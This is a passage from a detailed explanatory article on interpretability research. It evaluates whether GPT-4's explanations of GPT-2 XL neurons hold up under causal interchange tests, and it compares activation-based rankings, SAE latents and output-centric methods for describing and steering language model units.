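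| Concept | Share of explanations | One task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres: "2" gives "3.2" | Compare years: 1937 is "after" 1935 |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense: "play" gives "played" | Decide whether a verb takes an object: "have" does, "swim" doesn't |
| Locations | 4% | Name a capital: "Canada" gives "Ottawa" | Name a landmark's city: "CN Tower" gives "Toronto" |
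| Names of people | 1% | Choose a pronoun: "Alice" gives "she" | Name a governor's state: "Kay Ivey" gives "Alabama" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a verb's tense: "last night" gives "played" | Name the next day: "Wednesday" gives "Thursday" |
| Plural inflection | 0.1% | Make a verb agree: "trees" gives "were" | Choose a pronoun: "cats" gives "they" |

The prompt "The year after *Y* is" is an example to explain the method, not one of the twelve tasks. For each task, the researchers used one fixed template, collected at least 30 strings that express the concept, and checked that GPT-2 XL completed the prompt correctly with each string. They then paired the prompts at random to make 256 pairs of base and source prompts. An IIA near 50% on 256 pairs has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because the same strings recur in different pairs. A gap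 of two or three points between two rankings could therefore be chance.

For the rare concepts, even the smallest value of *K* selects many more neurons than are likely to have a matching explanation. If the explanations that mention plurals were spread evenly over the layers, each layer would have about six, but *K* = 1 selects 64 neurons per layer. More than nine tenths of the neurons "chosen by GPT-4's explanations" would then have explanations that do not mention plurals. For numbers, an even spread would give about 830 neurons per layer, enough to fill the selection up to *K* = 12. The comparison therefore tests the explanations for numbers, verbs and locations better than those for time expressions and plurals.

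Huang and colleagues also had to decide where in the prompt to swap neurons. In "The capital of Canada is", attention has to carry the information about the country from "Canada" to "is", where the model makes its prediction. They therefore swapped neurons in layers 1 to 24 at the concept's own tokens, and neurons in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. Trying every position and reporting the highest IIA would have taken more runs and inflated the scores.

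A fixed boundary between layers cannot suit every task. If attention has already copied the country to the last token by layer 15, swapping neurons at "Canada" in layer 20 is too late to change the answer. Swapping at the last token in later layers has a more basic problem. If GPT-4's explanation of a neuron as "names of countries" is right, the neuron fires on "Canada" but is inactive at "is" in both prompts, so swapping its activations there changes nothing. The token-activation ranking has the same weakness, since it also favours neurons that are active on the concept's tokens and inactive elsewhere. The problem does not arise in prompts that end with the concept's own token.

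### Detecting a concept and distinguishing its instances

Another feature of the design affects every layer. For example, two hypothetical neurons both fire only on numbers, so the explanation "numbers" satisfies Huang and colleagues' observational definition for both. The first neuron has the same activation on every number, while the second responds much more strongly to "2023" than to "2000".

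| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on "2000" | 5 | 1 |
| Activation on "2023" | 5 | 9 |
| Activation on other words | 0 | 0 |
| Change when the source is 2000 and the base is 2023 | 0 | −8 |

Swapping the first neuron replaces a 5 with a 5, so the model still answers "2024" and the neuron fails the test. It would fail with any pair of numbers, because its value is the same for all of them. The explanation is still correct, and the neuron may be important to the model, which has to recognise that "2023" is a number before it can add one. The second neuron's value depends on the number, so swapping it subtracts eight times its output weights from the residual stream. If later layers use the neuron's contribution to tell years apart, the answer may move towards "2001".

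When both inputs come from the same concept, the interchange intervention measures whether neurons distinguish the concept's instances rather than merely detect the concept. Huang and colleagues' definition would allow a broader test, because it includes prompts filled with strings outside the concept, such as "college" in place of a year. Swapping the first neuron's activation between "2023" and "college" would change it from 5 to 0. However, the strings in the experiment all came from the concept.

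*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its value on another input removes only the information that differs between the inputs and keeps what they share. This is useful for isolating a narrow task from, for example, general grammatical processing. But if every prompt contains a year, the replacement also keeps the information that a year is present.

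The ablation score ranks the two invented neurons in the opposite order. Suppose a text has four tokens, "2000", "2023" and two other words, and a simulator using the explanation "numbers" predicts the same activation on both years and none elsewhere. Once scaled, the simulation matches the first neuron exactly, so the correlation is 1, and the ablation score is also 1 as long as the neuron has some effect on the output. For the second neuron, the scaled simulation predicts 5 on both years, but the real activations are 1 and 9. The correlation is 0.66, which gives an ablation score of about 0.44 by the earlier approximation.

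Whether the stricter demand is fair depends on what the explanation is for. Huang and colleagues have model editing in mind. Someone who wants to change the capital that a model gives for Canada, or the year it calculates, needs neurons that carry the particular country or year, and a neuron that detects countries in general is little help. Huang and colleagues treat passing even one task as strong evidence for an explanation, and each failed task as a reason to trust it less. That is reasonable if "numbers" means that the model uses the neuron to identify which number it has read. But GPT-4 was explaining when neurons fire, and if "numbers" means only "fires on numbers", a failed swap is weak evidence against the explanation.

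Testing groups of neurons partly makes up for this. A neuron that fires only on "Canada" detects one country, but together with neurons for "France" and "Japan" it distinguishes countries. Swapping the whole group's activations between a prompt about Canada and one about France turns the "Canada" neuron off and the "France" neuron on in the Canada prompt. A ranking for a broad concept can therefore succeed if it includes many narrow detectors, but it will do badly if it consists mostly of neurons that respond equally to every instance.

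### Scores without any effect

An IIA above zero doesn't prove that a swap did anything. In the task with "Alice", the answer is "she" or "he". If half of the names call for each, a random base and source have the same answer about half the time. A swap that changes nothing leaves the base's answer in place, which is also the source's answer in those pairs, so the IIA is about 50%. More generally, if a share *p*ᵢ of the prompts has the answer *i*, the expected IIA without any effect is

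*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

This floor is higher when two answers are unevenly split. If 80% of the prompts call for one answer, the floor is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. For the next day of the week, it is 14% if all seven days are equally common. For capitals, where every string has its own answer, it is zero if the base and source always differ. An IIA of 60% would therefore be poor on a pronoun task but impressive on capitals.

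In a balanced task with two answers, a swap that merely disturbs the model also scores about 50%. Suppose it makes the model change its answer in 40% of cases, whatever the source is. The new answer is right when the base and source call for different pronouns and wrong when they call for the same one, so the gains and losses cancel. Leaving out the pairs with matching answers would lower an ineffective swap's score to zero, but the disturbance would then score 40% without transferring anything from the source. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) raises a similar concern in a study of models that judge from speech whether a person is cognitively impaired. With only two classes, any set of neurons that shifts the decision appears specific to the class it favours.

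The random baseline accounts for the floor, because the random neurons are tested on the same 256 pairs as the ranked ones. It also controls for the number of neurons. Swapping 3,200 neurons changes the layer's output more than swapping 64 does, whichever neurons they are, so a high IIA@50 means little unless it exceeds the IIA of 3,200 randomly chosen neurons. Huang and colleagues therefore require a causal explanation to select neurons with a higher IIA@*K* than randomly chosen ones.

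Choosing neurons at random does not control for how active they are. Most neurons are silent on most tokens, so a random set contains mostly neurons whose values hardly change in a swap. The token-activation ranking selects more active neurons, which have more activity to transfer even if they have no special connection to the concept. The study of speech models therefore used two controls. The researchers drew 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer, and for eight of the sets with the largest effects, they drew 20 more that were also matched on how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Huang and colleagues did not match neurons on activity, so part of any advantage over random neurons may come from activity alone.

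## What the causal comparison found

Choosing neurons by the tokens they fire on is a better way to change how GPT-2 XL handles a concept than choosing them by GPT-4's explanations. Huang and colleagues presented this result at a workshop in December 2023. Across their tasks, swapping the top neurons in the token-activation ranking gave the expected answer much more often than swapping the same number of neurons chosen by explanation. On most tasks, the explanations did about as well as random choice. The exception was numbers, where the explanations beat random choice but stayed far below the token-activation ranking.

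Huang and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without giving the numbers, so the ranking of the three methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

### Where the effects were

Accuracy rose as the researchers swapped more neurons. Swapping all the neurons in an MLP layer affected the answers on every task, most strongly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the answers changed only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together.

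In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token-activation correlation (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for about 80% of the causal effect. The researchers tested 12% and 25% but not 20%, so the 80% figure is presumably an estimate between those two points. If the effects of neurons add up, a neuron in the top fifth has on average 16 times the effect of a neuron outside it. Huang and colleagues point out that even this leaves hundreds of neurons per concept.

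The causal comparison found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. But the measure counts only the model's most probable next token. If a swap raises the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 20% but "Ottawa" remains the most probable token, the swap scores zero. The finding rules out single neurons that decide the answer, but it doesn't show how much each neuron contributes.

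The large effect in the first layer is also fairly easy to explain, because neurons there depend mostly on the current token. Giving them the values they have on "France" when the prompt contains "Canada" comes close to replacing the word, so a model that can name capitals correctly should then answer "Paris". The swap shows that later layers get the name of the country partly from these neurons. It doesn't show that the neurons represent locations as a category, so it doesn't fully support Huang and colleagues' claim that small subsets of neurons "encode certain high-level concepts".

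### Too few explanations for the rare concepts

The token-activation method can rank every neuron for any concept. Few explanations mention a rare concept, so a ranking based on explanations soon runs out of matching neurons. Huang and colleagues mark this limit in their plots with a dotted line at the share of explanations that directly mention the concept.

The table shows how much this matters at the smaller values of *K*, the percentage of neurons swapped. It gives the largest share of the selected neurons that could have a matching explanation, if matching explanations are equally common in every layer.

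| Concept | Matching neurons per layer | *K* = 1 | *K* = 6 | *K* = 12 | *K* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 832 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Verbs | 576 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 36% |
| Locations | 256 | 100% | 67% | 33% | 16% |
| Names of people | 64 | 100% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Time expressions | 19 | 30% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Plural inflection | 6 | 10% | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

When so few of the selected neurons match, the selection can hardly differ from a random one, even if the explanations are accurate. The results for plurals and time expressions are therefore very weak evidence against GPT-4's explanations, and the results for names are not much stronger.

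Numbers have the most matching explanations and are the only concept for which the explanations beat random choice, as we would expect if a shortage of matching explanations caused the poor results elsewhere. But the explanations may also have done better on numbers because numbers are easy to recognise from their written form, and GPT-4's explanations were more accurate for form than for meaning in the observational test. Verbs help to separate these two possibilities, because they have enough matching explanations to fill the selection at *K* = 6, yet the explanations still did no better than random choice. This is only moderate evidence against the explanations, because small selections have less effect on the answer whichever method chooses them.

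The result on numbers is the most damaging to the explanations, because a shortage of explanations cannot account for the gap between the two rankings. GPT-4 had linked enough neurons to numbers to fill the explanation-based selection up to *K* = 12, and the token-activation ranking was still far ahead in that range.

Most of the explanations in the test were poor. An average of only 35 per layer, for all subjects together, had simulation scores of at least 0.8, while the smallest selection contained 64 neurons per layer for a single concept. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that "even the most confident explanations" have little or no causal effect, but outside the early layers, where high scores are concentrated, the test could not isolate explanations that scored at least 0.8. It measured how well the released explanations work as a whole, and a set of explanations that all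 scored above 0.8 might do better.

### The ranking's head start

The token-activation ranking uses activations from the test prompts, which GPT-4 never saw. This is a considerable advantage because a neuron's activation on a given prompt is always the same, so a neuron that fires on "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is" during the ranking will have the same activation during the swap. An explanation such as "names of countries" only predicts that the neuron will fire on "Canada", and about a third of such predictions failed even among the neurons with the best explanations.

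Huang and colleagues don't report two controls that would help show how much of the ranking's success comes simply from choosing active neurons. One is a group of neurons that are as active on the same tokens as the chosen neurons but respond just as much to unrelated words. The other is a ranking of neurons by their average activations on ordinary text, without the test prompts.

However, the ranking uses only activations and has no information about whether changing a neuron will turn "Ottawa" into "Paris". The high accuracy is therefore a real finding about the model, not a result of circular reasoning. The head start also doesn't matter to someone who just wants the best neurons to edit, because they can run prompts through the model too. It matters only for judging how much GPT-4 learned about the neurons.

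### Finding neurons and judging explanations

The comparison treats explanations as an index in which a researcher looks up a concept and gets a list of neurons. An index can miss relevant neurons even if every entry is true. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on names of months and 5 on numbers. GPT-4 will probably write "months", because its prompt contains the strongest excerpts. This is a fair description of the neuron's strongest activity, but a search for numbers will miss the neuron. The token-activation ranking will find it, because an activation of 5 is high enough.

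The opposite can also happen. If a neuron fires equally on all numbers, the explanation "numbers" is right, but swapping one number for another has no effect. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes a related argument about image models, that setting neurons to zero and measuring the damage identifies the neurons a model relies on but does not test whether a description of a neuron is accurate.

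Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by defining causal explanations separately from observational ones. Their result is a good reason not to infer a neuron's causal role from its explanation. The observational test checks whether an explanation describes the neuron's activity, and the best explanations were partly right on that test.

### Other experiments on neurons chosen by activity

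Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that rankings similar to the token-activation rankings carry over to new text. This suggests that the head start is a less serious problem than it would be if token-activation rankings worked only on the prompts used to make them. They used two smaller GPT-2 models and described each concept by 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain it and a similar range of sentences that don't. They ranked units by average precision, which is high if a unit's strongest activations nearly all fall on sentences with the concept. Then they gave the model an unrelated opening and held the top units at their average values for the concept while it generated text.

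With 60 units held at their values for "bird", GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with text about an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 units held, the text degenerated into repeating "bird". Those 200 are 0.05% of the 414,720 units ranked, which included units other than MLP neurons. The method could also distinguish "lead" the metal from "lead" the position in a race, which a table of single tokens cannot do.

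Suau and colleagues also measured how many units it takes to make "she" and "he" equally likely after openings that mention an occupation. Over 1,037 openings, the median was about 15 units when using the concept "woman" to raise "she", and about 4 when using "man" to raise "he". For at least a tenth of the openings, one unit was enough, presumably because the model already gave the two words nearly equal probability.

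These numbers are far smaller than the hundreds of neurons in Huang and colleagues' result, but the experiments have different criteria for success. Suau and colleagues push the model towards a concept in general and measure a shift in probability. An interchange intervention succeeds only if the model gives the exact answer that belongs to another prompt. A few units may be enough to make the model mention birds, while replacing one country with another requires changing everything that distinguishes the two.

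The experiment also used lower-ranked units as a control, which is better than using random ones. For "The nurse said that", Suau and colleagues held the top 30 units for "man" at their usual values, then the next 30, and so on down the ranking. The probability of "he" was highest with the top 30 and tended to fall with lower-ranked groups. The probability of "she" after "The doctor said that" also tended to fall. Units just below the top also respond to the concept, so the decline suggests that a unit's rank is related to its effect. However, the decline was uneven, and the test covered only two openings.

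Antverg and Belinkov also avoided the head start by ranking M-BERT's neurons on one set of sentences and altering the neurons' activity on another. But their design favours the ranking by average activity in a different way, because the alteration moves each neuron by up to eight times the difference in averages that this ranking uses. For an attribute with two labels, the method therefore selects exactly the neurons that it will move furthest, and some of its lead over the classifiers may come from these larger changes.

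The side effects fit this suspicion. In the test that altered 50 neurons for Spanish gender, 37% of predictions had the wrong gender and another 12% were errors of some other kind. The simple ranking also didn't always work best. For English tense, neurons from a linear classifier gave the intended change slightly more often (37% to 51% of predictions, depending on the layer, compared with 34% to 46% for the simple ranking), although the classifier needed 50 or 60 neurons instead of 30.

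In both experiments, such neurons were better for adding something to the output than for removing it. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero, instead of moving them towards the other gender, produced the intended error in 0% of predictions. In layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons to zero without affecting the output in most cases. Suau and colleagues likewise found that setting units to zero did not remove a concept. Other neurons probably carry the same information, so the selected ones are enough to produce a concept but not necessary for it.

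*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) tested neurons chosen by average precision in newer models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model received one of 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and had to name which of five traits it measures. The researchers raised the neurons for a different trait to near their highest values and lowered those for the correct trait to near their lowest. A classifier applied to the model's internal state then switched to the intended trait in over 80% of cases for some traits. The model's own answers shifted less, by up to about 50%, and sometimes towards an untargeted trait. These effects required changing the top 30% of neurons, a large part of the network. The researchers selected the neurons using the same statements as in the test, as Huang and colleagues did for their ranking.

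*TopK Language Models* (2025) is a partial exception to the finding that no single neuron is enough. It describes models with a modified architecture in which only a limited number of units in a layer are active at once. The researchers labelled neurons by hand from the tokens with the highest average activation, as one would read a token lookup table. Adding a constant to one neuron in layer 21 made the model write about energy. The researchers chose neurons that respond to a narrow range of meanings and present the results as a demonstration, so the success rate for neurons in general is unknown.

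### Newer models and SAE latents

Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other architectures, and no published work appears to have repeated their comparison on the MLP neurons of a newer model. The nearest equivalent is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which uses SAE latents. Four of the earlier paper's five authors also worked on it. *AxBench* compares ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. Steering means altering a model's internal activity so that a concept appears in its text.

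For a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they either took the latent with that label on Neuronpedia or took the latent whose activations best separated 72 example texts with the concept from 72 without it. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The steering score combines the three ratings and is low if any of them is low. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

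| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent chosen by written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen by activation | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Direction from a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing latents by activation greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. This does not clearly contradict the result for GPT-2 XL, because the written labels had an advantage only in this comparison. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels, so every concept was certain to have a latent with a matching explanation. Each method also had to rely on one latent, whereas a ranking of neurons can include hundreds, and both methods steered the models poorly.

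The rest of the table is consistent with Antverg and Belinkov's experiment. A trained classifier and a simple difference between averages detect concepts equally well, but the difference between averages steers more than twice as well. It uses all the numbers in the layer at once, without choosing a unit. Detection alone is also not very impressive, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, about the same as the latents chosen by activation.

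Steering worked poorly partly because many latents respond to a word in the input without promoting it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined 100 latents from each layer of the same two models. In the first half of each network, latents tended to fire on the same tokens that their output weights point to, but strengthening them did little to make the model produce those tokens. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both measures. For example, one latent in layer 8 fires on "primary", but strengthening it a great deal made the model write "school school school", as if it had just read "primary".

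This helps to reconcile *AxBench* with the result for GPT-2 XL. An interchange intervention succeeds when it makes the model act as if it had read another word. Early-layer neurons that detect a token are well suited to that, and choosing neurons by their activation finds them. Steering requires the model to produce the concept, so researchers need some evidence of a unit's effect on the output. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a strong measured effect, the steering score in layer 20 of the larger model rose from 0.293 to 0.546. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports better steering in all three models tested when researchers chose latents by their effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour do not give the best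 steering.

Choosing latents by activation can still work if the match is close enough. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fires and tested how well this predicts each tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little measured effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*. Latents chosen without the filter for output effects were also "surprisingly causal" of their tags.

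Jørgensen and Hansen's result conflicts with *AxBench* less than it seems to. They could keep the concepts that have a good latent, while Wu and colleagues needed a latent for each of 500 concepts fixed in advance. Someone who has to edit one particular concept faces the same constraint as Wu and colleagues, and may find that no single unit matches that concept well.

### Choosing neurons to edit

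For GPT-2 XL, the evidence favours starting from activations, which requires only a few dozen prompts that contain the concept. Explanations written by a language model are still useful to a researcher who doesn't yet know which concepts to look for, as long as the researcher then causally tests the neurons found this way.

A high rank can't replace that test either. A researcher can rank neurons on half of the prompts, swap them on the other half, and compare the result with that of swapping equally active neurons unrelated to the concept. Counting the answers that change in unintended ways is also useful, because the ranking that changed Spanish gender most often also caused the most other errors.

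Huang and colleagues write that using GPT-4's explanations to decide which weights to edit would work about as well as picking neurons at random. That goes somewhat beyond their experiment, where each swap of activations lasted for only one prompt, whereas a weight edit is permanent and applies to every text. If the neuron also responds to "on Facebook" or to German word fragments, the edit will affect those too, and none of the twelve tasks would detect it.

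## Explanations of what a neuron does to the output

GPT-4's explanations and the token-activation ranking both rely on the text that makes a neuron fire. Neither uses the neuron's output weights, which determine what its firing does to the model's predictions. A researcher can instead explain a neuron by the words it makes more or less likely, and can list those words without running the model on any text.

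### Vocabulary projection

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the current position, after the last layer. Vocabulary projection applies this final step to a single neuron's output weights:

1. For every token *t*, the model has a list of numbers *u*ₜ, which is as long as the residual stream (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL). The model rescales the stream and computes its product with *u*ₜ, which gives the token's score, or logit. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds of coming next by about 2.7.
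2. A neuron with activation *a* and output weights *v* adds *a* times *v* to the stream. Leaving aside the rescaling and any reaction by later layers, this changes the logit of *t* by *a* × (*u*ₜ · *v*).
3. The researcher computes *u*ₜ · *v* for every token in the vocabulary and sorts the results. The neuron promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom.

For example, in a tiny model whose stream has two numbers, a neuron might have the output weights (2, −1). If the token "war" has the list (3, 1), its product with those weights is 5. The product is −4 for "peace" with (−1, 2), and 0 for "the" with (1, 2). An activation of 0.5 then raises the logit of "war" by 2.5, lowers that of "peace" by 2 and leaves that of "the" unchanged. A negative activation reverses these effects, which matters in models with gated MLPs, where neurons often have negative activations.

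The list describes only the neuron's direct effect. Later layers also process the neuron's output and may amplify, cancel or transform it. The list is a less reliable guide to the model's output for neurons in early layers, because many layers follow them.

### One writer, three kinds of evidence

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether evidence about outputs leads to better written explanations. GPT-4o mini was the explainer throughout, and it wrote from one of three kinds of evidence:

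- **Top inputs:** the texts that most activate the unit, as in the standard procedure.
- **Projection:** the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the unit's vocabulary projection.
- **Amplification:** the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers hold the unit at a high value while the model reads 32 random passages of 32 tokens. Unlike projection, this includes the reaction of later layers.

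Projecting all the MLP units in Gemma-2 2B takes about 140 times less computation than running the model on the 25,000 passages that Neuronpedia uses to find top inputs. Amplification needs separate runs for each unit.

The researchers tested whether each explanation predicted when the unit fires and how it affects the output. For the first test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the explanation and five that should not. The explanation passed if the unit's average peak activation was higher on the first five. For the second test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two other randomly chosen units. GPT-4o mini then received the explanation and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the explained unit, with a one-in-three chance of guessing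 correctly.

The tables show the percentage of explanations that passed each test. The last column gives the best result from any combination of the three kinds of evidence.

| Predicting firing | Top inputs | Projection | Amplification | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 87.2 |
| Residual stream latents, Gemma-2 2B | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 67.0 |
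| MLP latents, Gemma-2 2B | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 56.6 |
| Residual stream latents, Llama-3.1 8B | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 37.2 |
| MLP latents, Llama-3.1 8B | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 65.8 |
| Residual stream latents, GPT-2 Small | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| MLP latents, GPT-2 Small | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 51.2 |

| Predicting the output | Top inputs | Projection | Amplification | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
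| Neurons, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| Residual stream latents, Gemma-2 2B | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| MLP latents, Gemma-2 2B | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Residual stream latents, Llama-3.1 8B | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MLP latents, Llama-3.1 8B | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Residual stream latents, GPT-2 Small | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| MLP latents, GPT-2 Small | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 40.9 |

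Explanations from top inputs predicted firing best in every row of the table, usually by a wide margin. On the output test they usually came last, but the differences were smaller. One exception was latents in Llama's residual stream, where they did clearly better than explanations from projection and about as well as those from amplification.

The neurons' firing score of 85.6% is not comparable to the latents' 56.6%, because an unrelated explanation is more likely to pass for a neuron. A neuron in Llama rarely has an activation of exactly zero, so an unrelated explanation should pass about half the time, depending on which set of five sentences happens to have the higher average activation. A latent's activation is zero on most text, so an unrelated explanation usually gives two averages of zero and fails.

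On the output test, the neurons' score of 36.9% is barely above chance, which is one third. If the judge recognises the right texts for a share *x* of the neurons and guesses for the rest, its score is *x* + (1 − *x*)/3. Under that assumption, it recognised the texts for about 5% of the neurons, compared with about 19% when the explanations came from projection. Output evidence made a large relative difference, but the judge still couldn't tell from most of these explanations what the neuron does.

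The researchers also adjusted the amplification so that every unit changed the next-token probabilities by a similar amount. This is fair to units with small effects, but a unit can then pass even if its ordinary activations hardly affect the output.

### What the combinations add

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined evidence either by giving all of it to GPT-4o mini to write one explanation, or by joining separate explanations end to end. Pooling the evidence was generally better for predicting firing, and joining the explanations was better for predicting the output. For latents in Gemma's residual stream, pooling all three kinds of evidence scored 66.6% on firing and 64.9% on the output, about eight to ten points higher than the best single kind on each test.

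The neurons gained much less from pooling. Pooling everything scored 86.2% on firing, about the same as top inputs alone, and 41.8% on the output, four points below projection alone. A more elaborate method uses only inputs and picks the best of several candidate explanations by simulation score. It reached 89.8% on firing but 39.0% on the output. Better writing from the same kind of evidence therefore mainly improved how well the explanations described firing.

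Explaining some units requires both what activates them and what they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe one that is active mainly on text about business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. In a manual comparison of 100 latents, the explanations from top inputs and from projection were similar for 41%. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the explanation from projection was broader. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. The comparison used explanations that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs may be more common among latents in general.

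Output evidence can reveal inputs that a search through text has missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as never active and built prompts from their projection and amplification tokens. In the residual stream, 62% of these latents activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% in the MLPs. In 73% of the successful cases, the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough.

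### Splitting a neuron's weights

The projection of a polysemantic neuron mixes several lists of tokens, and the top tokens in the mixture may not represent any of the lists well. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights into several directions they call vocabulary channels. Each channel points to a small group of tokens.

The method looks for directions whose projections are unusually concentrated. If *z* is a token's logit in the projection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary, the measure is

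kurtosis = average of ((*z* − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If a direction raises 10 tokens out of 1,000 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, its kurtosis is 95. Neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing one concept tend to have high kurtosis. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

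For each neuron, ROTATE repeats three steps up to 50 times:

1. It starts from a random reflection of the neuron's weights *w*, which gives a new direction *v*, and adjusts the reflection to increase the kurtosis of *v*'s projection. A penalty of 1 − cos(*v*, *w*) keeps the direction from straying too far from the original weights.
2. It saves *v* as a channel.
3. It hides the tokens with the most extreme logits, so that the next search has to find a different group.

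The search uses no text, but the language model that describes each channel is given the channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that match it best.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a channel's description as faithful if the neuron was significantly more active on 40 examples written to fit it than on 40 that did not. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, depending on the layer. For comparison, they also tested the descriptions of the SAE latents that best match each neuron's weights, and 33% to 49% passed. The pass rate expected by chance was 17% to 25%.

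The SAE latents had two sets of descriptions, which helps separate the effect of the evidence from that of the directions. One set came from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4 had seen only top inputs. The other used the same procedure as the channel descriptions, which also included tokens from the projection. Switching to this procedure raised the pass rate by 1 to 5 percentage points. Describing channels instead of latents, with the same procedure, raised it by another 10 to 22 points, so the choice of directions mattered more than the additional evidence.

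As a baseline, the researchers repeatedly took the top tokens of a neuron's ordinary projection, hiding each batch before taking the next. On Gemma, this did no better than chance. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. But this baseline used the neuron's input weights to predict when it fires, so the result doesn't show that a list from the output weights fails to predict the output.

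The same is true of the pass rates of 46% to 71%, which concern only firing. For the output, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from the output weights and had the model put the remaining weights into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common. This shows that the channels are separate parts of the weights, but not how often the neuron makes those tokens appear in ordinary text, because the researchers fed the weights directly to the model.

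### Descriptions assembled from many channels

Avrahamy and colleagues explained a whole neuron by having a language model merge the descriptions of up to 50 channels into two texts, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. Both texts are useful for a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma, which activates positively on technical text about negation or plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". A token table would include both kinds of activation, but an explanation written only from the highest activations would leave out "until".

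A judge model compared these merged descriptions with two alternatives on 150 Llama neurons, choosing the one that better explained each activation. The merged descriptions won two to three times as often as the alternatives. On moderately strong activations (ranked 100 to 500), they won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the 2024 explanations that researchers had selected by simulation score. On the strongest activations, they nearly tied with explanations written from both top inputs and projection. They are therefore better mainly at explaining activations below a neuron's peak.

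However, the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron. A description that covers many concepts is more likely to fit such a text, and it isn't penalised for including concepts that don't activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues' test would penalise this, because it also counts strings that fit an explanation but don't activate the neuron. The comparison therefore shows that the merged descriptions miss fewer of the texts that activate the neuron, but not that they are more precise.

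### Scoring an explanation against altered text

The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues asks a judge to choose among three sets of texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a graded alternative called intervention scoring. The subject model writes one text normally and another while the researchers alter the unit. A second language model, the scorer, reads each text and assigns a probability to the explanation *z*. The score is

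*S* = average of [log *p*(*z* | altered text) − log *p*(*z* | normal text)]

where the average is over many prompts. If the log probability of "words associated with reputation" is −20 after a normal text and −15 after an altered one, that prompt contributes 5. An explanation that suits any text gains nothing, because its probability is the same in both cases.

A strong enough intervention makes any unit easy to explain, because the model may just repeat one word. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of the same strength, measured by how much they change the next-token probabilities.

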